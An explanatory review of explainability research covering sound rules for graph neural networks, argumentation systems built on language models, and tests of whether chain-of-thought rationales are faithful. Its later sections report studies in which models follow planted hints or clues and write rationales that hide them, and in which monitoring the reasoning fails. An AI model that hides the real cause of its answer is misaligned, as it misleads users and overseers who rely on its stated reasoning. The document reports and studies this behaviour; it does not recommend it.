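Many graph neural networks average the values of a node's neighbours instead of adding them or taking the maximum. Averaging causes a new problem, because adding a fact can dilute the others even if every weight is positive. For instance, a network can label a person if at least half of their neighbours have that label, so one more neighbour without it can reverse the prediction. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) identifies which rules can still be sound for such networks when they have no negative weights.

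Very few rules can be sound for a network that averages over neighbours. Suppose the rule that anyone who advises a graduate student is a professor is sound. The network must then classify someone as a professor even if they advise one graduate student and a million people about whom the database contains nothing else. With so many such people, the average is almost the same as if the database contained nothing else about any of the people advised. Morris and Horrocks prove that the network must therefore also classify someone as a professor if they advise only people about whom nothing else is known. The rule about graduate students can thus be sound only if the cruder rule "anyone who advises anyone is a professor" is sound too.

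Their theorem extends this to a large class of rules whose conclusions still hold when more facts are added. Each sound rule in the class follows from simpler sound rules, which mention only an object's own labels and the types of relation it has. Checking one of these simpler rules takes a single run of the network on a tiny database.

Morris and Horrocks then looked for sound rules in trained networks. One data set, LUBM, describes universities, with their departments, staff, students and publications. The networks without negative weights were 91.5 per cent accurate on it, against 97.1 per cent for unrestricted ones. They turned out to follow rules such as these:

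- Everything is a publication.
- Anyone who advises someone is an associate professor.
- All graduate students are research assistants.

The first rule has no premises, so the network labels every professor and department a publication. Morris and Horrocks trace this to the data, in which publications have no incoming connections. The network learned to use the label for things it receives no information about, and because it had no negative weights, it couldn't remove the label when information arrived. On average, they found two rules without premises in each network trained on LUBM, and 29 in each network trained on a set of facts from Freebase.

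These rules are sound for the model but very unreliable about the world, which makes them useful for finding the model's errors. An accuracy of 91.5 per cent would not lead anyone to suspect that the network treated a department as a publication, but a person who reads the rule can see the mistake at once.

A network can also follow sensible rules that this method can't find. On the data with symmetry rules, the networks that averaged neighbours were 100 per cent accurate but had a mean of only 0.4 sound rules. When Morris and colleagues used networks that added neighbours up instead, all the symmetry rules were sound. Designers who want provable rules may have to choose a different type of network, even if it is no more accurate.

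Morris and Horrocks can always construct a sound rule for a single prediction. The rule describes everything in the database within a few steps of the person concerned, and it limits how many neighbours that person may have, because extra neighbours could dilute the average. It also covers any other case that fits the description. On LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average, which is long for an explanation of why someone is a student. Looking for a simpler sound rule first reduced the average to 11 conditions.

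### Proving that some features are enough

An abductive explanation also gives feature values that guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take, but removing any one of them would lose the guarantee. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical or numerical constraints, can prove that a set of values has both properties.

Suppose a bank's model adds 3 points for a steady income and 2 for a guarantor. It subtracts 2 for a large debt and 1 for a recent change of job, and it grants a loan at 1 point or more. Nina has a steady income, a guarantor, no large debt and no recent change of job, so she scores 5 and gets the loan. To explain this, the program releases her features one at a time. After each release, it asks the solver for the lowest score that the free features could produce:

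| Feature released | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent job change | Income, guarantor, no large debt | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | Leaves it free |
| No large debt | Income, guarantor | 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 2 | Leaves it free |
| Guarantor | Income | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | Fixes it again |
| Income | Guarantor | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | Fixes it again |

The explanation is that Nina has a steady income and a guarantor. The rule "grant the loan to anyone with a steady income and a guarantor" is therefore sound for this model, and the proof covers applicants the bank has never seen. LIME's weights describe the model only near one case.

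The explanation depends on the order in which the program releases the features. If the program had started with the guarantor, then tried income, debt and job change, it would have ended with a steady income and no recent job change. That explanation is also correct, because those two values guarantee at least 3 − 2 = 1 point. Each explanation is sufficient for the loan, but neither is necessary. Without her guarantor, for example, Nina would still have 3 points.

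The proof also does not make the explanation faithful, because the model added up all four features for Nina, including the two that the explanation leaves out.

The guarantee can also be stricter than necessary because it covers impossible cases. A solver without medical constraints will consider pregnant male patients, and may keep an extra feature in the explanation just to rule them out. Adding a constraint that excludes impossible patients gives shorter explanations, but the proof then depends on that constraint, and typing errors in hospital records can violate it.

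### How far the proofs reach

In Nina's case, anyone can find the lowest score by assuming the worst about each free feature. Hidden layers make this much harder, because a debt might lower the output through one neuron and raise it through another. Many networks use neurons that output their total if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off), so a solver may have to check different combinations of on and off neurons. If the largest of Yin and colleagues' graphs were such a network, its 56 hidden neurons would allow up to 2^56 combinations, or about 72 quadrillion. Solvers can discard many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every network.

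Explanations also tend to get longer as the number of features grows. In a photograph, the solver can give any colour to the pixels it has not fixed. It can often make the picture show something else by recolouring them, so a guarantee may require fixing a large part of the picture.

Checking whether a graph neural network follows one given rule takes little computation. Finding the rules it follows takes far more, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of labels and relations. Morris and Horrocks could check rules with up to four conditions on LUBM. On the Freebase data they stopped at one condition, which already gave 56,169 possible rules. Their experiments used networks of only two layers and took 34 days of computing time in total.

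These methods cannot be applied to large language models. Such models are transformers, and in 2024 Rago knew of no translation of transformers into argument graphs. The rule test of Morris and colleagues requires activation functions that never fall as their input rises. Some language models use the GELU function, which dips before it rises, and Morris and colleagues say it is unclear how to extract sound rules from networks that use it. Transformers also combine information using weighted averages whose weights change with the input, so the dilution problem could arise in a more complicated form.

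With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. A faster solver would not be enough, because someone first has to define the rule's premises in terms of the input. In a table of patients, "under eight" picks out an exact set of rows. In ordinary text, a doctor could write that the patient is seven, that she started school two years ago, or that she was born in the year of the last flood. Nobody can list every text that means a patient is under eight, so nobody can state exactly which inputs a proof about the rule would have to cover.

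It is possible to prove that a trained network follows a rule if its input is restricted enough. For the Dutch law on repairing damage, a tester could write one standard description of a case with a slot for each of the ten facts, run a language model on all 1,024 versions with random variation switched off, and compare every answer with the law. If every answer matched, this would prove that the model follows the rule for that description, provided it always gives the same answer to the same text. If the tester changed "the act was his fault" to "he was to blame", they would have to run all the affected cases again.

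## What changes when a language model writes the argument tree?

Developers who cannot prove that a language model follows a rule can have the model write out its arguments, then use a fixed calculation on those arguments to determine the system's output. The written tree then determines the answer, as MYCIN's rules did. But a learned model produces the arguments, and often the links and scores too.

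### Searching for premises that the model accepts

Early systems of this kind built entailment trees, in which each statement follows from the statements directly below it. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 trees for school science questions. Three student annotators built them, mostly from an existing stock of science facts. According to *METGEN* (2022), the average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. The annotators accepted a step if its conclusion was something "a person would typically infer", a looser standard than logical proof.

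Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, trained a language model to propose premises for a statement, score how likely a statement is to be true, and score whether a set of premises entails a conclusion. EntailmentBank contains only good steps, so they collected bad ones from the output of an early version of the model. Their example of a bad proof is that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers labelled thousands of the model's premises and steps as true or false.

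Given a multiple-choice question, Entailer works as follows:

1. It turns each answer option into a statement and scores the statement directly.
2. It proposes several sets of premises for the statement and scores every premise and every step.
3. It multiplies the scores within each set and keeps the set with the highest product.
4. It tries to prove each premise in the same way, and keeps the new proof only if it scores higher than the premise did by itself.
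5. It outputs the option with the highest-scoring proof.

For example, the model had low confidence about whether a suit of armour conducts electricity. Suppose it scored that statement at 0.60, but gave 0.98 to "a suit of armour is made of metal", 0.97 to "metals conduct electricity" and 0.95 to the inference from these two premises. The proof would score 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.90, so the argument would make the answer more certain. A proof that Jupiter is the largest planet adds little, because the model already gives that statement a very high score.

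Answering through proofs did not make Entailer less accurate. On two sets of science questions, its best version scored 75.2 and 75.4 per cent, while the same model answering directly scored 75.2 and 74.1. Six annotators from the researchers' own institute compared Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from another system, Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70 per cent of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34 per cent of Macaw's explanations. The comparison covered 100 questions, all with correct answers, so it did not test how convincing the proofs of wrong answers are.

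Tafjord and colleagues also examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. About a third of the failures came from a false premise. One proof claimed that plants in a desert grow closer together because scarce water forces them to. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false, and it passed the check because the model that wrote it also scored it. Nearly half of the failures came from bad reasoning, including proofs that merely restated the conclusion.

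Tafjord and colleagues call a proof truthful if the model "believes" its premises, meaning that it answers yes when asked whether they are true. A truthful proof can therefore have false premises. They call a proof faithful if the answer follows from it, but a small design change can remove that property. When they let the system use either its best proof or its direct answer, depending on which had higher confidence, about one answer in six was no longer guaranteed to be the one with the best proof.

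### Arguments on both sides

Entailer looks only for reasons in favour of each option. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models argue both for and against a claim:

1. A prompt asks the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may reply that it has no valid argument.
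2. A second prompt asks how confident the model is that each argument is valid, from 0 to 100 per cent. The answers become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD, the gradual semantics from the loan example, computes the claim's strength. The system outputs "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

The claim needs a base score as well, which can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate. With a neutral score and two arguments, the DF-QuAD formula reduces to:

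strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (supporter's score − attacker's score)

The system therefore outputs "true" exactly when the model gave the supporting argument the higher score.

If the model scores the claim as well as the arguments, its score for the claim can outweigh them. For example, for the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking one at 0.70, and the claim finished at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these numbers imply that the claim's base score was about 0.71. The model had therefore already rated the claim as probably true, and the two arguments together added only 0.04.

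The table shows accuracy averaged over all 22 combinations of model and data set that Freedman and colleagues tried. Half of the claims in each data set were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasons step by step before it answers.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 85% |
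| Confidence in the claim, no arguments | 66% | 82% |
| Two arguments, model scores the claim | 67% | 83% |
| Two arguments, neutral score for the claim | 61% | 74% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. This is true only if the model also scores the claim itself, and asking for that score without the arguments gives almost the same result. When the answer is based on the arguments alone, accuracy drops by about six points. Adding a second layer, with arguments for and against each of the first two, changed average accuracy by only about a point in either case. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write and score arguments better.

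The main benefit is that users can change the result. In one case, the system wrongly classified a claim as false because an attacking argument that contained a fallacy had a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 changed the output to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for this kind of reasoning.

Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, never lowers the claim's strength. Someone who tells a chatbot that it is wrong has no such guarantee. However, a correction may leave the claim's strength unchanged. If one attacker has a strength of 1, its factor in the DF-QuAD formula is 1 − 1 = 0, so the attackers' product stays at zero even if the user disproves every other attacker. The quadratic energy semantics avoids this by meeting a stricter condition. Under either semantics, the guarantee also covers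 mistaken corrections, so a user who wrongly lowers the score of a sound objection gets a result closer to the one they want.

### Retrieved documents as arguments

A language model that argues from memory may invent its evidence. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this risk by searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, but the search may return irrelevant or wrong ones. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats each document as an argument. A language model labels the documents as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and discards the irrelevant ones. It then labels which of the remaining documents support or contradict one another. Every argument starts with a base score of 0.5, and the quadratic energy semantics computes the verdict.

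The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini with ten retrieved documents. The political evidence came from Reddit and included a lot of misinformation.

| Method | Public health claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Documents in the prompt | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| Same, told to ignore irrelevant ones | 65.4% | 70.3% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

Here the argument structure did improve accuracy. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant documents did not help, so the gain seems to depend on labelling the documents separately, on the calculation, or on both. However, some of ArgRAG's answers may have no argument behind them, because when the model labels every document irrelevant, the system asks it for an answer directly.

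Starting every document at 0.5 gives a careful medical trial the same initial score as a careless one. In an example from Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, the system accepts a claim that two documents support and one contradicts. A user who knows the underlying studies then lowers one supporting document's score to 0.1 and raises the contradicting document's to 0.9. The claim's strength falls to 0.46, and the system rejects it. Without such a user, two documents that repeat the same press release could each count as support for the claim and for the other.

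*Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) objects that systems like ArgRAG do not make the retrieval itself interpretable. If the search misses a document that refutes the claim, the argument graph will lack the corresponding attack.

### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A correction to any of these trees affects only the case at hand. The next case gets a new tree, possibly with the same mistake. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, designed a system called ArgEval that builds general trees in advance from policy documents. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines:

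1. A language model reads the guidelines and lists the possible treatments. It found 179, of which the researchers kept nine common ones.
2. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against, and gives each one a base score and a condition. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning.
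3. When a patient arrives, the model reads the case description and fills in the facts that the conditions mention. The program removes the arguments that do not apply, and DF-QuAD computes how strongly to recommend each treatment.

The general trees are explicit rules backed by a document rather than past cases. A doctor could compare them with the guidelines before anyone uses the system for patients. ArgEval also uses less computation than the other methods in the experiment, because it generates the arguments only once.

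The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of age, tumour location and three other features. An oncologist helped to write and check the rules that supplied the correct recommendations. With the open model gpt-oss-20b, the scores the model gave when asked directly matched the correct label 87.8 per cent of the time, while ArgEval's matched 44 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on its settings. With Qwen3, direct answers matched 86.3 per cent of the labels and ArgEval's matched 63 to 88 per cent. Dejl and colleagues think ArgEval's results vary so widely because a mistake in a general tree affects every later patient.

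Corrections spread in the same way. Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval with a match rate of 80.1 per cent and examined its recommendations for one patient. It ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy, neither of them suitable, above a drug that was a possible treatment. They made two corrections:

- **Surgery:** The tree contained the right objections, but the model had not recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. They clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract.
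- **Radiotherapy:** They raised the scores of the arguments against the high dose and lowered the scores of those in favour, until the treatment's strength fell just below 0.5.

The match rate over all the patients rose to 87.8 per cent, level with direct answers. The system's score for ranking the treatments, out of 1, rose from 0.965 to 0.978, compared with 0.958 for direct answers. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so clarifying the facts about surgery could have improved recommendations for up to 120 of them.

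This is evidence that one correction can improve many later decisions, but the researchers made the corrections themselves, and they list user studies as future work. The match rate is also lenient. "Recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "not recommended" any score from 0 to 0.5, and "maybe recommended" any score from 0.25 to 0.75. If these ranges include their endpoints, a program that always output 0.5 would match every label but could not rank the treatments, so the ranking measure is better evidence.

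The two corrections also have different justifications. Anyone who knows where the thalamus is can confirm that the model misread the case. The new scores for radiotherapy have no such basis, because the researchers chose them to produce the recommendation they wanted. If a doctor adjusted the scores to suit an unusual patient, the change would also affect ordinary patients.

### Mining arguments from a finished report

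A program can also build an argument graph from text that already exists. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, demonstrate this on risk assessments written by a panel of language-model agents:

1. A language model marks the passages that state a claim or a premise.
2. A classifier takes pairs of these statements and decides whether the first supports the second, attacks it or is unrelated to it.
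3. The user supplies a list of facts, which enter the graph as fact nodes. A fact node can attack a statement, but no statement can attack a fact node.
4. A solver searches for large admissible sets, which cannot include a statement alongside a fact that attacks it.

They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. On student essays, their best model scored 94.44 out of 100 for marking the words that belong to arguments, and 86.97 when the start and end of each passage had to be exactly right. For classifying relations in short argumentative texts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 out of 1 after extra training, and the much smaller classifier that the pipeline uses scored 0.79.

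Even the better of these scores leaves many mistakes in a graph. The 0.81 is an average over the three kinds of relation. Over all pairs together, GPT-4.1 was right 81.6 per cent of the time. Suppose a graph has 50 links and each has a 0.816 chance of being right:

- The expected number of wrong links is 50 × 0.184, or about 9.
- If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 links are right is 0.816^50, or about 1 in 26,000.
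- If the errors are independent, a chain of three links is entirely right with a probability of 0.816³, or about 54 per cent.

If errors were independent, each link would need to be right 99.9 per cent of the time for a 95 per cent chance of a graph with no wrong links. Errors are unlikely to be independent, because misreading one statement can make all its links wrong. At the same error rate per link, this clustering makes an error-free graph more likely but does not change the expected number of wrong links.

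Missed attacks are a particular problem because omitting one can reverse the result, as it did in the tetracycline case, which had three attacks. The smaller classifier found only 69.6 per cent of the attacks in its test. If its errors were independent, it would find all three tetracycline attacks about a third of the time (0.696³ ≈ 0.34).

A long document would probably also gain false links. Fifty statements form 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, most of them unrelated. The smaller classifier wrongly linked 18.7 per cent of the unrelated pairs in its test. At that rate, a document with 50 real links would gain about 450 false ones, and the estimate of nine wrong links in 50 would be far too low. Cakar and Kristensson can reduce the number by comparing only statements in nearby sections. The rate for risk assessments may also differ, because the classifier's training and test data came from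 about 290 short texts.

To demonstrate fact-checking, Cakar and Kristensson hand-picked statements from a risk assessment and planted facts that contradicted them. The program found the contradictions. This shows the mechanism works, but it does not measure how many real mistakes the program would catch or how many true statements it would wrongly flag. The method also requires a list of relevant facts.

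A graph mined in this way describes the finished report, but the agents may have reached their conclusions differently. Cakar and Kristensson accept this because they want to judge machines' arguments the way people judge one another's.

### What the calculation leaves unexplained

Each of these systems fixes the last calculation but takes much of its input from learned models:

| System | Source of the arguments | Source of the links | Source of the scores |
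|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Argumentative language models | Language model | The prompt asks for support or attack | Language model |
| ArgRAG | Retrieved documents | Language model | 0.5 for every argument |
| ArgEval | Language model, from guidelines | Language model | Language model |
| Cakar and Kristensson | Language model, from a report | Classifier | None |

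*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations from systems that are themselves argumentative as faithful by definition. This is true of how the verdict follows from the tree, but not of how a language model produced the tree. Suppose a model scores an argument for granting a loan at only 0.4 because of the applicant's surname. The tree correctly shows the score and its effect on the verdict but doesn't mention the surname, so the applicant can dispute the score without learning why it was low.

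The model's arguments and scores for the same claim can also vary between runs, because Freedman and colleagues used a setting that makes its output partly random. The calculation gives the same result each time for a given tree, but small differences in the scores can change that result. With a neutral score for the claim, scores of 0.71 for the supporter and 0.70 for the attacker give "true", and swapping them gives "false". Yin, Miller and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing semantics keep a ranking of options stable when the evidence or the weights change slightly.

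People can still check the arguments against what they know, and a tree helps them decide where to look. In their work on contestability, Yin and colleagues calculate how sensitive a claim's strength is to the weight of each link. A reviewer with 50 links to read could use these sensitivities to start with the most influential ones.

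## Does a model's written rationale describe how it reached its answer?

Most language models write some reasoning and then an answer, rather than producing an argument tree. No fixed calculation connects the reasoning to the answer, so the answer may depend on the reasoning or on the question alone.

Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about models that reason in writing. GPT-4o judged that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the reasoning as an account of what the model had computed.

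Barez and colleagues set several conditions for a faithful rationale, including that its steps affect the answer and that it discloses every critical cause of the answer. A rationale can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a model refuses a loan after writing three sentences about the applicant's debt, but it wrote about debt only because of her surname. The three sentences affect the answer, but they omit her surname, the cause that matters most to her. Most tests check one condition at a time, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

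### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a rationale leaves out a cause of the answer by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the rationale mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt, with the options reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models defended their wrong answers in detail without mentioning the pattern.

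Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave more obvious hints to models trained to reason at length. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and a supposed grading program that accepted only one answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

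These results show that the rationales left out a cause of the answer, but they don't show that the written steps had no effect. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Their analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

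In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. They first reproduced the usual result with small open models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the rationales did not mention it. They then had the models write many rationales for each question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had an almost 0.9 probability of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts.

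But a user normally reads only one rationale. If each of 16 attempts independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. A model could therefore reach that score while leaving the hint out of almost nine in ten rationales. The other small models stayed below 0.5 with the professor hint. Extra attempts made little difference for any of the three when the hint was in the question's metadata or in marks beside the options.

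Zaman and Srivastava's better evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when it sees the plain question and the rationale it wrote for that question. The researcher then makes two changes, one at a time:

- **Direct effect:** Add the hint to the question but keep the old rationale. If the probability rises to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20.
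- **Indirect effect:** Keep the plain question but insert the rationale that the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability rises to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the rationales did not mention the professor. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the rationales, so the models had not simply added them after settling on an answer. A reader of such a rationale still can't see why the model chose those steps over others.

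It is also hard to tell whether a rationale mentions a hint. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to do this. Only 36 per cent of the rationales it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the actual mentions. Their findings did not change when they repeated some of their other tests using only rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

### Removing or corrupting steps

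In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with dots, and had the model answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model had apparently not needed the reasoning.

By this measure, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger models in the same family. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tests whether that result holds for other families. As its title suggests, the measure may partly reflect accuracy, because a model that can answer an easy question without writing anything will keep its answer however the written reasoning is changed.

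The tests also give conflicting results for individual rationales. Zaman and Srivastava took rationales that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and up to 60 per cent for one model.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including several whose weights are not public. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model only one sentence and counted how often it returned the original answer, which they call sufficiency. The table shows some of the results for judging whether reviews are positive and for school mathematics.

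| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that the exceptions are models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them by rewarding success on reasoning tasks.

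This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Suppose a reviewer calls a film slow, dull and badly acted, and the model writes a sentence about each fault. Removing any one sentence leaves the other two, so the answer stays "negative" and the necessity is zero, even if the model used all three. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a necessity of 0.1 per cent would imply at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which is implausible. But two routes are enough if either leads to the answer by itself, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact. The review also stays in the prompt, so the model can read it again.

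The result for o4-mini looks more like a measurement error. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6 per cent of the time when given the review and one of its own sentences. The program that read the answers may often have failed to find one and counted that as a changed answer. Correcting one such program lowered Claude Opus's necessity on sorting news articles from 73 to 3.5 per cent.

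Kimi's result in mathematics is also odd. It solved 2 per cent of the problems when it had to answer without writing any steps, but when given the problem and a single sentence of reasoning, it returned its original answer 90.9 per cent of the time. It may have worked the problem out again, in which case the test does not measure what it used to reach its original answer.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) identified a more general flaw in tests that put mistakes into the reasoning. The solutions in a popular collection of mathematics problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last third of a solution also corrupts the stated answer. Doing so lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points. After Garcia deleted just the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96 to 92 per cent.

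In the first result, the late steps of the reasoning seemed to matter most because the model was mostly copying the last line. Garcia confirmed this by giving models correct reasoning with a wrong answer line at the end. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63 to 100 per cent of the time. Phi-4, which has 14 billion, followed it 30 per cent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1 per cent. The flaw may therefore matter little for the largest models, although Garcia did not test any.

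These solutions came from the problem collection, so the experiment shows how models read finished reasoning, not how they write their own. Garcia separately checked models as they wrote and found that they had settled on the final answer early less than 5 per cent of the time. So a model can work out a problem step by step and still copy the last line when it reads someone else's solution. Garcia recommends that researchers first measure how often a model answers correctly from the question alone, note where the text states the answer, and corrupt every part of the text, not just one.

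### Changing the activations instead of the text

A model that reads an edited rationale may notice the edit and work around it. Activation patching leaves the text as it is and changes the numbers that the network computes from it, which are called activations. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used it on puzzles about made-up names. Suppose that Blorp's friend is Grunkum, Grunkum's teacher is Fimble and Tazzle's teacher is Womp, and the question is who teaches Blorp's friend. The test works as follows:

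1. The model writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Fimble", and answers "Fimble".
2. The researcher changes one fact, so that Blorp's friend is Tazzle, and runs the model again. The researcher saves the activations at the point where the model writes "Tazzle".
3. The researcher returns to the original run and inserts the saved activations where the text reads "Grunkum".
4. If the model now answers "Womp", it used the content of its first written step.

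This result is more informative than a drop in accuracy, because a model that was merely confused by the interference would be unlikely to answer "Womp". Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers inserted the activations at a random place. On the same puzzles, editing the written name produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases.

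Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much models rely on their written steps. But part of the gap between editing and patching may arise because the patch leaves the original name in the text and in the network's earliest layers. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and its rate fell from 68.4 per cent on two-step puzzles to 29.7 per cent on six-step ones. The researchers told both models to write out every step and counted only runs with a correct answer in the right format, so models could well rely on their steps less in ordinary reasoning.

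Patching can also estimate how much of an answer passes through the whole rationale. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, replace the activations at every position in the rationale with activations from a run that had no rationale. They measure how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls, and call this fall a. They then do the same at randomly chosen positions outside the rationale, which gives a fall of b, because any interference can do damage. The rationale's influence is:

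influence = (a − b) / (a + b), or zero if a is smaller than b

If a is 2 and b is 0.5, the influence is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. In the pilot, the influence was zero for both factual questions and reached 0.56 for one logic question. The pilot used eight questions and a model with half a billion parameters, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about larger models.

Patching requires access to a model's internals, which the customers of most AI companies don't have. But anyone can check whether a system carries out an action stated in its rationale. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran this check on Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes its reasons and plans a path for the car. When the reasons included stopping, the planned path kept the car moving 37.9 per cent of the time. One part of the model writes the text and another plans the path,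 and the design doesn't guarantee that they agree.

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the camera images and covered part of them. In 14.3 per cent of runs, the path changed while the stated reasons stayed exactly the same, so anyone monitoring only the text would have missed the change. Both changed in 83.4 per cent of runs, which the researchers count as faithful. That is too generous, because the stated reasons also varied in 88 of 100 scenes when only the random seed changed.

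### When the model has to write to reach the answer

A rationale might be a better guide to how a model reached its answer if the model can't do the task without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues that took some work to decipher. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The models could not easily guess the answers, which were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options.

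METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write out its reasoning to understand the clue. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of deciphering the clue nor mentioned using it. A second language model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't.

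METR's standard is looser than the one in Anthropic's study. A rationale can pass if it shows the calculation, even if it describes the clue's numbers as coming from a dream. When METR required the rationale to acknowledge that the model had used the clue, the models did so unreliably, even on difficult clues. The looser standard suits someone who wants to catch a model cheating, but it is less helpful to a loan applicant who needs to know the actual reason for a refusal. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because the models otherwise tended to ignore them.

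Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need to write out one part of a task while something else influences its answer without being written down. For example, it might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into other units, but take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step.

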